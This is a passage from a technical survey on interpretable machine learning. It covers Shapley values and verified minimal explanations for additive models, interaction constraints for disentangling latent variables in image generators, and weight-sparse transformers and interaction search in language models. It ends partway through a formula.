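When features are added one at a time to a model with only pairwise interactions, each pair's interaction is credited to the feature added second. Reversing the order credits it to the other feature, so the average of the two results is exactly the Shapley value. For a model with 40 features, this requires evaluating 80 combinations of present and absent features. The method fails for three-way interactions. In $x_1x_2x_3$, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 3, 2, 1 both give $x_2$ nothing, although its Shapley value is $\tfrac13$.

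The shortcut is exact for the sum inside $g$, but not necessarily for the final prediction. If $g$ is an exponential, as is common in models of insurance claims, it turns a sum of separate effects into a product, so all the features interact in the final prediction. The shortcut would then give an insurer an exact account of the logarithm of the predicted claim rate.

Enouen and Liu describe additive models and Shapley explanations as dual. Their 2025 paper, *InstaSHAP: Interpretable Additive Models Explain Shapley Values Instantly*, builds on the same connection. Once the purified terms of an additive model are available, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares of those terms.

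### The smallest set that guarantees a prediction

Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction, but they don't identify which features are enough to determine it. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that, when held at their actual values, guarantee the predicted class under any permitted change to the other features. The permitted changes are usually small, for example up to 0.1 in each feature. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set.

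Researchers check a set with a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a region. Each check can be slow because verification is NP-hard, and for general networks the number of checks needed to find the smallest set can grow exponentially with the number of features. Most methods therefore use a greedy search, which starts with all the features fixed and tries freeing them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if freeing it could change the prediction. This takes one check per feature, but the result depends on the order in which the features are tried.

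Suppose an additive model approves a loan if the score is at least 0, and an applicant scores 5. Letting income vary within the permitted changes could lower the score by up to 4, debt by 2, age by 2 and savings by 1. A greedy search that starts with income lets it vary, keeps debt and age fixed because varying either as well could push the score below 0, and then lets savings vary. Its explanation is the two fixed features, debt and age. Letting debt, age and savings vary instead would lower the score by at most 5, so fixing income alone is enough to explain the approval.

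In an additive model, these losses add up, so the smallest explanation comes from freeing the features with the smallest losses first. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an algorithm for networks with a separate subnetwork for each feature. Exact losses are hard to calculate, but sorting the features only requires knowing which losses are larger. For each subnetwork, the verifier repeatedly halves the range that contains the worst output, until no two features' ranges overlap. A binary search then finds how many features the algorithm can free, which takes about five checks of the full model for 30 features.

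If two losses are almost equal, separating them takes more steps. In the worst case, the total number of checks grows linearly with the number of bits needed to write down the model, which is still far slower than exponential growth.

On a breast cancer dataset, the algorithm found explanations averaging 4.0 features in 36 seconds, compared with 16.6 features in 635 seconds for a greedy search in a fixed order. On credit data, a greedy search that frees the least sensitive features first found explanations almost as small as the algorithm's (3.82 features compared with 3.76) but took three times as long. On the FICO credit-score data, the algorithm's explanations were much smaller than that search's (5.6 features compared with 9.5) but took longer to find (318 seconds compared with 250).

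Bassan and colleagues also tried replacing the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced points on each curve, much as one would to plot it. This took about five seconds on the credit data and seven on the FICO data, but when they checked the explanations with the verifier, only 31% and 25%, respectively, were sufficient. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, making a feature look safe to free when it isn't. Even a detailed plot of an additive model therefore doesn't prove how the model behaves between the points.

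### Why interactions make the problem hard again

When features interact, the losses from freeing them no longer add up. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with features between −1 and 1, freeing $x_1$ can lower the output by 2, and freeing $x_2$ as well can't lower it further. Refaeli and colleagues argue that this makes the problem as hard as it is for general networks, even if each interaction involves at most a constant number of features. Under standard assumptions, an exact method would again need exponentially many checks in the worst case.

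The proof turns a logical formula into an additive network. The formula consists of several conditions, such as "A and not B", and is true if at least one condition holds. Each condition gets a term that outputs 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $\tfrac12$ from the sum of the terms gives a score that is positive exactly when the formula is true. Each term uses only the features in its condition, so the interactions stay small. Finding a small sufficient explanation then means finding a few feature values that guarantee the formula is true, which can be very hard.

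The proof as printed has a gap. It limits every condition to a constant number of variables but also requires one condition to contain all the variables in the formula. The whole formula can then have only a constant number of variables, which makes the problem easy.

The conclusion still holds, because one can start from a different problem that is known to be hard. That problem is to decide, for a formula with three variables in each condition, whether some choice of values for the variables $x$ makes the formula true for all values of the remaining variables $y$.

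The network represents each $x_i$ by two features, $a_i$ and $b_i$, which both currently equal 1. In the conditions, $a_i$ stands for "$x_i$ is true" and $b_i$ for "$x_i$ is false", and the network subtracts a large penalty if both are 0. The $y$ variables become ordinary features whose current values satisfy at least one condition. The explanation may use as many features as there are variables in $x$. The penalty forces it to fix exactly one of $a_i$ and $b_i$ for every $i$, which chooses a value for $x_i$. An explanation of that size exists exactly when the original problem has a solution, and no term involves more than three features.

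### Two ways around the difficulty

Refaeli and colleagues' first solution is to require a stronger guarantee that is easier to check. A set of fixed features is strongly sufficient if the prediction can't change even when different terms use different values for the same free feature.

Their example has three yes/no features and two terms, $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$ and $f_{23}(x_2,x_3)$. The actual input is $(1,0,1)$, and the question is whether fixing $x_1$ and $x_3$ is enough:

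| Value of the free feature $x_2$ | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both terms | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 in both terms | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 in $f_{12}$, 1 in $f_{23}$ | −2 | −2 | −4 |

The score is positive for both real values of $x_2$, so $\{1,3\}$ is a sufficient explanation. It isn't strongly sufficient, because the impossible combination in the last row makes the score negative. Any strongly sufficient set has to include $x_2$, because freeing it can lower $f_{23}$ by 5 and the score is only 1.

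This caution makes the losses of different terms additive again. For each term, a verifier estimates upper and lower bounds on the loss for every choice of free features. There are three choices for a pair and 63 for a group of six. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest set whose total loss is no larger than the score, once using the upper bounds and once using the lower ones. If both searches give the same size, the set from the upper bounds is the smallest strongly sufficient one. Otherwise, the verifier tightens the bounds and the program repeats both searches. The number of rounds grows at most linearly with the length of the model's description, but each round still involves NP-hard problems.

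The second solution keeps the ordinary guarantee but requires a sparse model. It merges terms into one group if they share a feature or are linked by a chain of terms that do. Each feature then belongs to a single group, so two groups can't use contradictory values for it. In the three-feature example, merging the two terms gives a group whose score is 1 for both values of $x_2$, so the method correctly accepts $\{1,3\}$.

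The features in $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ already fall into separate groups. At $(1,1,1,1)$ the score is 2. If the features may take any value between −1 and 1, freeing both $x_1$ and $x_2$ can lower the score only to 0, but also freeing $x_3$ or $x_4$ could make it negative. The smallest sufficient explanations are therefore $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. For $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$ they would be $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, although every Shapley value would still be 0.5.

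Merging helps only if the groups stay small. If a model includes every pairwise interaction, all its features fall into one group and merging offers no advantage. The groups stayed small in the SIANs that Refaeli and colleagues trained on medical data.

### Results on nine datasets

Refaeli and colleagues tested the sparse method on models with interactions of at most two features. Each cell below gives the average share of features in the explanation and the average time:

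| Dataset | Sparse method | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 19.5%, 867 s | 25.7%, 1,070 s | 23.7%, 1,090 s |
| Bike Sharing | 23.5%, 243 s | 29.1%, 582 s | 32.7%, 2,216 s |
| Breast Cancer | 1.6%, 46 s | 2.4%, 172 s | 1.7%, 166 s |
| California Housing | 15.7%, 50 s | 16.9%, 10 s | 15.8%, 10 s |
| COMPAS | 19.7%, 40 s | 31.5%, 1,334 s | 23.7%, 168 s |
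| Diabetes | 8.8%, 69 s | 11.6%, 79 s | 9.7%, 59 s |
| German Credit | 31.3%, 216 s | 66.3%, 3,064 s | 54.8%, 1,620 s |
| Heart Disease | 18.9%, 183 s | 24.5%, 921 s | 24.9%, 1,445 s |
| HELOC (FICO credit scores) | 21.1%, 710 s | 55.2%, 2,991 s | 62.3%, 3,216 s |

The sparse method found the smallest explanations on every dataset. On German Credit, it needed about six of the 20 features, compared with 13 for the fixed-order search. It was five times slower than either greedy search on California Housing. It was also slightly slower than the sensitivity-ordered search on Diabetes, although the paper's text mentions only California Housing as an exception.

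Time limits probably explain much of the largest differences in size, because an interrupted greedy search leaves untested features fixed. On German Credit and HELOC, the fixed-order search took 50 minutes or more on average, close to the limit of about an hour, so many of these searches were probably incomplete. On California Housing, where the greedy searches took only ten seconds, the sensitivity-ordered search found explanations almost as small as the sparse method's. The sparse method's main practical benefit on larger problems may therefore be that it finishes within the time limit.

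The tests of the stronger guarantee used models with every pair of features. This method was faster than both greedy searches on eight datasets, but it found the smallest explanations on only four. On COMPAS it needed 50.6% of the features, compared with 39.9% for the sensitivity-ordered search. On California Housing it took 72 seconds, compared with 18, and its explanations were also larger.

California Housing has only eight features, so an exhaustive search can try every subset. The smallest explanations averaged 1.26 features, compared with 1.57 for the strong method, whose extra caution made its explanations about a quarter larger. The exhaustive search was about as fast as the strong method on this dataset, but on German Credit it did not finish for any of the 200 cases.

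For one Heart Disease patient, the model predicted no disease, and the strong method found that five features were enough to guarantee that prediction. These included the type of chest pain and whether exercise caused angina. The sensitivity-ordered search returned eight features. Refaeli and colleagues say that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method proves this only for the stronger guarantee, so a smaller ordinary explanation might exist.

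These guarantees also depend on how far the other features may move. The experiments allowed features to change by a tenth of a standard deviation. On Diabetes, the explanations found by exhaustive search contained 0.62 features on average, so for many patients no feature had to stay fixed. An explanation with no features proves that the prediction is stable within this range, but gives the patient little information about the reasons for it. When the continuous features in Heart Disease could vary over their whole range in the training data, the strong method's explanations grew from 29% to 61% of the features.

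The sparse method becomes much slower when larger interactions are allowed. On Bike Sharing, raising the maximum interaction size from two features to three increased the average time from 243 to 914 seconds, while accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 91.8%. With interactions of four features and merged groups of up to six, accuracy reached 93.0%, but the method produced a usable explanation within the time limit in only 32% of cases.

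## Restricting interactions between latent variables in image models

The networks discussed so far take measured, named inputs, such as age or blood pressure. An image generator produces pictures from latent variables, the numbers in its latent code, and its training data contain only pictures. "Disentangled" therefore has its second sense here, in which each latent variable or block of latent variables corresponds to one factor. The interactions are between latent variables, and each pixel is a separate output.

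### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can be sure of finding these factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent numbers $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

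$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These numbers are also independent and standard normal. A second program could start from $u_1$ and $u_2$, convert them back into $z_1$ and $z_2$, and draw the same pictures. Changing $u_1$ changes both of the original factors, so a representation that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other. Someone who sees only the pictures can't tell which program made them.

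The theorem applies to any two or more independent latent variables that have a density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. For example, one can transform each uniform variable into a normal one, rotate them as above, and transform each result back to a uniform one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random seeds for each setting. All six methods were variational autoencoders (VAEs), in which an encoder compresses each image into a latent code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Most added a penalty to make the latent variables statistically independent. This penalty can't exclude the rotated program, because the rotated program's variables are independent too. On average, the choice of method explained only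 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels.

The theorem applies to arbitrary generators. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out, it does not account for structure that real ones may have, and a limit on interactions is one such structure. Suppose a picture has four pixels with the values $z_1$, $z_1^2$, $z_2$ and $z_2^2$. No pixel contains an interaction between $z_1$ and $z_2$. In terms of the rotated variables, however, the second pixel is

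$$z_1^2 = \tfrac12 u_1^2 + u_1u_2 + \tfrac12 u_2^2,$$

which does contain one. A rule against interactions therefore excludes the rotated program, even though it produces the same pictures.

The rule does not help with every picture. A pixel with the value $z_1$ is a plain sum in both sets of variables, and a pixel with the value $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ equals $u_1^2 + u_2^2$. So the rule helps only if the pixels also respond to the latent variables in nonlinear ways that differ enough from each other.

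### The Hessian Penalty

Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, had already tried such a rule without a theorem to support it. The Hessian is the matrix of a function's second derivatives. For an output $G$ of the generator, their penalty is the sum of its squared off-diagonal entries,

$$\mathcal{L}_H(G) = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{\partial^2 G}{\partial z_i\, \partial z_j}\right)^2,$$

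which is the mixed-derivative test turned into a training loss. Of all the outputs, the one with the largest sum sets the penalty.

Computing every second derivative would be slow, so Peebles and colleagues estimate the sum from random directions $v$, whose entries are 1 or −1. With two latent variables, the second derivative along $v$ is $H_{11} + H_{22} + 2v_1v_2H_{12}$. If $H_{12}$ is zero, this is the same for every choice of signs. Otherwise it varies, with a variance of $4H_{12}^2$, so reducing the variance reduces the interaction. They approximate each value by

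$$\frac{G(z + \epsilon v) - 2G(z) + G(z - \epsilon v)}{\epsilon^2}$$

with $\epsilon = 0.1$, usually for two random directions. This takes five runs of the generator, however many latent variables it has. With two latent variables, subtracting the value for the signs $(1,-1)$ from the value for $(1,1)$ gives Di Cecco's four-point difference, divided by $\epsilon^2$, so the penalty also works for ReLU networks.

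They applied the penalty to ProGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. One dataset mixes 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 line drawings of shoes. The others contain about 10,000 computer-generated images each, in the style of CLEVR, a collection of scenes with simple solid objects. The generator had 12 latent variables, except in one test with three. The table compares ordinary ProGANs with ones that Peebles and colleagues fine-tuned with the penalty for the same number of steps:

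| Dataset | Path length | FID | Largest second derivative on the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes and drawings | 3,154 → 554 | 10.8 → 17.3 | 65% → 81% |
| CLEVR, one factor | 30.3 → 10.0 | 9.0 → 4.5 | 79% → 88% |
| CLEVR, four factors | 64.5 → 39.7 | 3.8 → 6.1 | 69% → 86% |
| CLEVR, four factors, three latent variables | 698 → 62 | 3.4 → 26.8 | 75% → 82% |
| CLEVR, ten factors | 84.4 → 74.7 | 5.5 → 7.1 | 64% → 85% |

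Path length measures how much the image changes when the latent code moves slightly. FID (Fréchet inception distance) is a rough measure of image quality, and lower is better for both. The last column gives the share of pixel values whose largest second derivative involves a single latent variable. The penalty weakened the interactions, but image quality fell on four of the five datasets.

None of these numbers measures whether a latent variable stands for one factor, so Peebles and colleagues looked at the pictures. When the data had one true factor, the penalty switched off all but one of the 12 latent variables. On the shoe data, one variable changed drawings into photographs as it passed zero. But in the scenes with two objects, one variable controlled the colours of both objects, although these vary independently in the data.

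Removing every interaction would also be wrong for a single object, because its separate variables still act jointly on a pixel, as in the earlier example of the white disc. Peebles and colleagues apply the penalty only to the first ten of the generator's 13 convolutional layers, so the later layers can still combine the variables.

Researchers can also use the penalty to analyse a generator that is already trained. Peebles and colleagues froze BigGAN, a large image generator, and searched its latent space for directions that interact as little as possible. For pictures of golden retrievers and churches, they found directions that correspond to rotation, zoom and colour. The separation was incomplete, since extreme zooming sometimes changed the background behind a dog.

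### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, group the latent variables into blocks, typically one for each object, and forbid interactions only between blocks. Their decoder draws a separate image from each block and adds the images together:

$$f(z) = \sum_{B} f^{(B)}(z_B).$$

An object's colour and position can interact freely inside its block. If every block contains only one variable, the condition is the same as a Hessian Penalty of zero, so the theory also helps explain the earlier results.

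They prove that an autoencoder with such a decoder separates the true blocks under three main conditions:

- The process that really generates the images is additive over blocks of the same sizes. Both it and the learned decoder are smooth, and no two latent codes give the same image.
- The true process is sufficiently nonlinear.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly.

Near every point, each learned block then depends on exactly one true block. For the matching to be the same everywhere, it must also be possible to move between any two latent codes in the training data without leaving the range of codes the data cover, and each block's own image must determine that block's latent variables.

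The nonlinearity condition makes the lesson of the four-pixel example precise. It concerns the first derivatives of the pixel values with respect to the latent variables, and the second derivatives with respect to variables in the same block. Each derivative gives a list with one entry per pixel value, and no list may be a weighted sum of the others. Two balls with two coordinates each give four first derivatives and six second derivatives, three per ball, so the image needs at least ten pixel values. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. A linear process always fails the condition because its second derivatives are zero.

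The theorem doesn't require the latent variables to be independent, so one ball may tend to follow the other. It also doesn't separate the variables within a block. A learned block might describe a ball's position along two diagonal axes instead of horizontally and vertically. Smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer kinds of image, and someone has to choose the blocks before training. The theory doesn't cover two identical objects, since swapping them leaves the image unchanged.

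An additive decoder can also draw combinations that it has never seen. Suppose the training images show two balls at various heights, but never both in the upper half. For an additive process, the four-point difference is zero at every pixel, so

$$f(\text{high}, \text{high}) = f(\text{high}, \text{low}) + f(\text{low}, \text{high}) - f(\text{low}, \text{low}).$$

All three images on the right occur in the training data, and together they determine the missing one. Disentanglement alone would not determine it, because a decoder without this restriction could draw anything for the missing combination.

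Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with images of two balls. They measured how well the learned latent variables predicted the true ones, using rank correlation for heights and the $R^2$ of a regression tree for two-dimensional positions. Each score below is an average over ten random starts, as a percentage:

| Test | Ordinary decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only, training combinations | 70.6 | 91.5 |
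| Heights only, unseen combinations | 73.7 | 89.5 |
| Positions, independent | 53.9 | 92.2 |
| Positions, dependent | 78.1 | 99.9 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images well, so a low reconstruction error didn't indicate whether the model had separated the balls. The additive decoder correctly drew images with both balls in the upper half, while the ordinary decoder failed. The standard errors were as high as 7.6 points, but most of the gaps between the decoders were much larger. The conditions were favourable, however, because the process that made the images was additive by design and, for the tests with two-dimensional positions, Lachapelle and colleagues removed every image in which one ball was behind the other.

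### Interaction asymmetry

Objects in real scenes affect how other objects look. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) therefore drop the ban on interactions between objects. They assume instead that parts of the same object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, while moving the whole car leaves the street intact.

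They measure complexity by the number of derivatives it takes to make an interaction disappear. For any latent variables $z_i$ and $z_j$ from different blocks, the generator $f$ has to satisfy one of these conditions at every pixel:

| $n$ | Condition | What different objects may do at one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0$ | Only one object affects the pixel at a time |
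| 1 | $\dfrac{\partial^2 f}{\partial z_i\,\partial z_j} = 0$ | Their contributions add up |
| 2 | Every third derivative that includes both $z_i$ and $z_j$ is zero | Products $c\,z_iz_j$ with a fixed $c$ may also appear |

Brady and colleagues call these "at most $n$th-order" interactions, but they define the order by derivatives rather than by the number of features. Under this definition, two objects that only add light to the same pixel have a first-order interaction, though they have no feature interaction in the usual sense.

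The chosen condition must hold between blocks but fail within them, meaning that any division of a block into two parts must violate it. This must remain true after any linear change of variables within the block. Suppose $n = 1$, a block has variables $a$ and $b$, and a pixel has the value $ab$. Changing the variables to $a+b$ and $a-b$ removes the interaction, because $ab = \tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$. If a second pixel has the value $a^2$, no linear change of variables removes the interaction from both pixels, so the block can't be split.

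Brady and colleagues prove, for $n$ up to 2, that a model separates the true objects if it represents the data without losing information and its own blocks satisfy the same condition. If such a model spread one object over two blocks, those blocks would have to interact in a more complex way than the condition allows. The proof also assumes that the derivatives of different blocks are sufficiently independent, much as in the theorem for additive decoders, and that the data cover a suitably connected range of latent codes.

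The earlier theories are special cases. When $n = 0$, the assumption is equivalent to one that Brady and others proposed in 2023, under which each pixel depends on only one object at a time. When $n = 1$, the condition between blocks is the same as for an additive decoder. The nonlinearity condition of Lachapelle and colleagues implies the remaining assumptions, and Brady and colleagues suspect that their own assumptions are strictly weaker.

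With $n = 2$, a model can still predict unseen combinations if the condition holds for all latent codes. The four-point difference of $c\,z_1z_2$ is $c$ times the product of the changes in $z_1$ and $z_2$. A small range of training images is therefore enough to determine $c$, which is the same everywhere else.

### Training with an attention penalty

Penalising third derivatives directly would be too expensive for images, and the right $n$ is usually unknown. Brady and colleagues instead use a Transformer as the decoder and discourage interactions of every kind. For each pixel $l$, the decoder gives block $k$ an attention weight $A_{lk}$, and the weights for a pixel add up to 1. The penalty adds up

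$$\sum_l \sum_{j<k} A_{lj}A_{lk}$$

and averages the result over the data. A pixel with weights of 1, 0 and 0 adds nothing, one with 0.9, 0.1 and 0 adds 0.09, and one with three equal weights adds $\tfrac13$. If a weight is zero, the derivative of the pixel with respect to that block is zero as well, so a penalty of zero corresponds to $n = 0$. The reconstruction error pushes the other way when a pixel really depends on two objects.

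The full loss is the reconstruction error plus $\alpha$ times this penalty and $\beta$ times the usual VAE penalty, which discourages the model from using more latent variables than it needs. Brady and colleagues tested the model on two datasets. Sprites images have two to four flat shapes that rarely overlap, on a black background, and CLEVR6 images have two to six solid objects with shadows and reflections.

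They used two measures based on the derivatives of each pixel with respect to each block. The first, J-ARI, assigns every pixel to the block with the largest derivative and compares the resulting regions with the true objects. The second, JIS, is the largest block's share of the total derivative, averaged over pixels, and reaches 100% if each pixel depends on only one block. The scores are averages over three random seeds:

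| Encoder and decoder | Sprites, J-ARI | Sprites, JIS | CLEVR6, J-ARI | CLEVR6, JIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, separate decoding | 89.2 | 91.4 | 97.0 | 95.3 |
| Slot Attention, Transformer | 90.1 | 73.6 | 95.4 | 63.1 |
| Transformer, no penalty | 80.5 | 57.0 | 92.7 | 54.8 |
| Transformer, attention penalty only | 82.8 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Transformer, VAE penalty only | 92.6 | 92.8 | 96.6 | 80.3 |
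| Transformer, both penalties | 93.6 | 95.0 | 96.5 | 83.8 |

Slot Attention is an encoder designed to assign parts of an image to different blocks. "Separate decoding" means using a Spatial Broadcast Decoder, which draws each block separately and combines the results with a mask.

The model with both penalties separated the objects about as well as these more specialised designs, but most of the improvement came from the VAE penalty. Adding the attention penalty raised JIS by 2.2 points on Sprites and 3.5 on CLEVR6, while the changes in J-ARI were within the variation between seeds. The attention penalty alone made both scores worse on CLEVR6. Brady and colleagues found that the VAE penalty sometimes reduces the attention penalty as a side effect, which could explain why adding the attention penalty helps so little. The combination works, but these results are weak evidence that restricting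 interactions is what separates the objects.

These tests also cover only the separation of objects. Brady and colleagues did not test unseen combinations, for which the restriction would also have to hold outside the training data.

### Occlusion, shadows and reflections

Occlusion is a clear example of objects interacting. Suppose two balls, the front one with brightness 0.8 and the back one with brightness 0.5, can cover a pixel on a black background. When both cover the pixel, its brightness is 0.8, but an additive decoder would give 1.3. The four-point difference is $0.8 - 0.8 - 0.5 + 0 = -0.5$.

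Lachapelle and colleagues accept that additive decoders can't represent occlusion. The image models that inspired their theory handle it with masks, which set how much each object contributes to a pixel. Each mask depends on all the objects, so these models' decoders are not additive. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest that the simpler additive case may still help explain how these models work.

Some shadows are easier to handle. Lachapelle and colleagues note that their results also hold if a known, reversible change to the pixel values, such as taking logarithms, makes the image additive. A shadow that halves the brightness of whatever it falls on always subtracts the same amount from the logarithm, so the interaction disappears. This doesn't work for occlusion, because the front ball replaces the brightness behind it instead of multiplying it.

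Brady and colleagues agree that $n = 0$ and $n = 1$ allow only trivial interactions, and present the products allowed by $n = 2$ as a way to model objects that really affect each other. But these products are a poor match for occlusion. Under their condition, the mixed derivative between two objects at a given pixel is a polynomial in the latent variables. In a typical scene, this derivative is zero over a whole range of positions where both objects are far from the pixel. A polynomial that is zero throughout such a range is zero everywhere, so the two objects could never interact at that pixel, even when one moves in front of the other. The same argument applies to local shadows and reflections, and to any larger $n$.

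The trained Transformer is not bound by this limit, because the attention penalty only discourages interactions. In example images from CLEVR6, it reproduced the reflections of objects in each other, while the Spatial Broadcast Decoder left them out. That decoder's JIS is higher (95.3, compared with 83.8) partly because it omits interactions that are in the images. The Transformer's success with reflections supports using a soft penalty, but the theorem doesn't explain it, since a scene with local reflections violates the theorem's assumptions.

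## Language models: sparse connections in training, interaction search afterwards

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. If each token counts as a feature, a text often has hundreds of features, and the same word can appear at any position, so a fixed set of curves and heatmaps is of little use. Researchers who want a readable language model have instead restricted the connections between its internal units. Others leave the model unchanged and search for the few groups of words that interact in a particular text.

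Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in alternating steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and small networks called MLP layers process each token's numbers separately.

### Training with most weights at zero

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The models started dense, and the share of weights kept fell steadily over roughly the first half of training. They still computed gradients for the zeroed weights, so a connection could return if its weight grew large enough.

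They also tried the random gates that Neural Interaction Transparency uses to remove features. At every level of sparsity in a small language modelling test, the gates gave a slightly higher loss than keeping the largest weights.

Sparse connections are meant to reduce superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units and one unit therefore serves several unrelated purposes. A unit with only a few connections is less able to serve several purposes.

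To find out which units perform a particular task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used gradient descent to learn an on/off switch for every unit, minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the number of units left on. Units switched off stay at their average value over the training data. The resulting circuit is the smallest set of units they can find this way that still reaches a chosen loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Removing only the circuit severely damages performance, so the model does depend on these units.

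The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. An early MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive for any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first number to decide where to look, and copies the second number from there to the end of the text.
3. The sign of the copied number determines which closing mark the model predicts.

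The two MLP units and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections in total, so the explanation leaves out 32 that the task doesn't need. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the circuit's units have the same meaning throughout the training data.

At the same loss on the general training data, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense models' circuits. Part of this difference arises because the search removes units, not individual connections, so every connection between two remaining units of a dense model counts, however weak.

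Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Adding units while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

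### Few connections, many interacting words

Seet and colleagues attribute the high-order interactions in neural networks to their dense connections. Dense connections and high-order interactions often occur together, but limiting one doesn't limit the other. In a neural additive model, the units inside each single-feature subnetwork are fully connected, yet the model has no interactions between features. If each unit in a network takes input from only four others, a unit four layers up can still depend on $4^4 = 256$ inputs.

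In a transformer, even one attention head can combine every word in the text. If $q$ is the query at the last token, and token $t$ has the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$, a head with one channel for each computes

$$\sum_t \frac{e^{q k_t}}{\sum_u e^{q k_u}}\, v_t.$$

The denominator of the attention softmax sums over every token the head can attend to, so changing one word changes how much attention all the others receive. The model uses the same few weights at every position, so a circuit with a handful of connections can process a text of any length the model accepts.

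Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied shows the difference. It determines whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two, and its simplified form has seven nodes and four connections. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole text, and a second head responds only if that average is high enough. Each bracket contributes separately to the average, but the threshold makes the effect of one bracket depend on the others.

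Suppose the threshold lies between one open bracket and two, and an analyst masks brackets without changing the length of the text. If the text has two open brackets, the output is 1 only when both are unmasked, which is a pair interaction of 1. If it has three, any two are enough. The Möbius coefficients are then 1 for each of the three pairs and −2 for the triple, which sum to the correct output of 1. In general, a set of $s$ brackets has the coefficient $(-1)^s(s-1)$, so ten open brackets produce an interaction of order ten, even though the circuit still has four connections.

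The circuit also makes it possible to predict errors on new inputs. Because it averages over the text, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should dilute the signal until the model treats it as flat. The model made both errors. Dense models of similar ability also misclassified the long lists, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way, although a different mechanism could fail on the same inputs.

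### Cost and the link to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for this is about 16 times faster than the rest of the chip, and zeros scattered through a matrix don't speed it up. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

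They instead tried to link a small sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP step, a learned map called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates in the opposite direction. Training also includes hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other. It pushes the predictions from these runs towards the dense model's.

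The bridges let researchers change a single unit in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. Changing the unit for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to predict a single mark after a double one. In a test of whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was in the right direction but weaker. These tests show that the bridges can find directions that control the dense model's predictions, but not that the dense model computes those predictions with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

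In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models without choosing a task first. They set one nonzero weight at a time to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%.

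Of the weights sampled from the OpenAI model, 15.0% reliably passed the test on text that the rule writer had not seen. The fairest comparison is between two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. The pass rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable short description. The test covered only MLP weights, so it doesn't show how readable the attention weights are.

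### SPEX: finding a few interactions among many words

Post-hoc methods can examine a dense model directly. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) masks different combinations of words in one text, records the model's output each time, and fits a simpler function to the results. The output is the score for a class if the model is a classifier, or the log-probability of its original answer given the masked prompt if the model writes text. As with other post-hoc methods, the results depend on the choice of baseline input, which here is the mask token.

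Let $m_i = 1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. SPEX writes the output as

$$f(m) = \sum_T F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} m_i},$$

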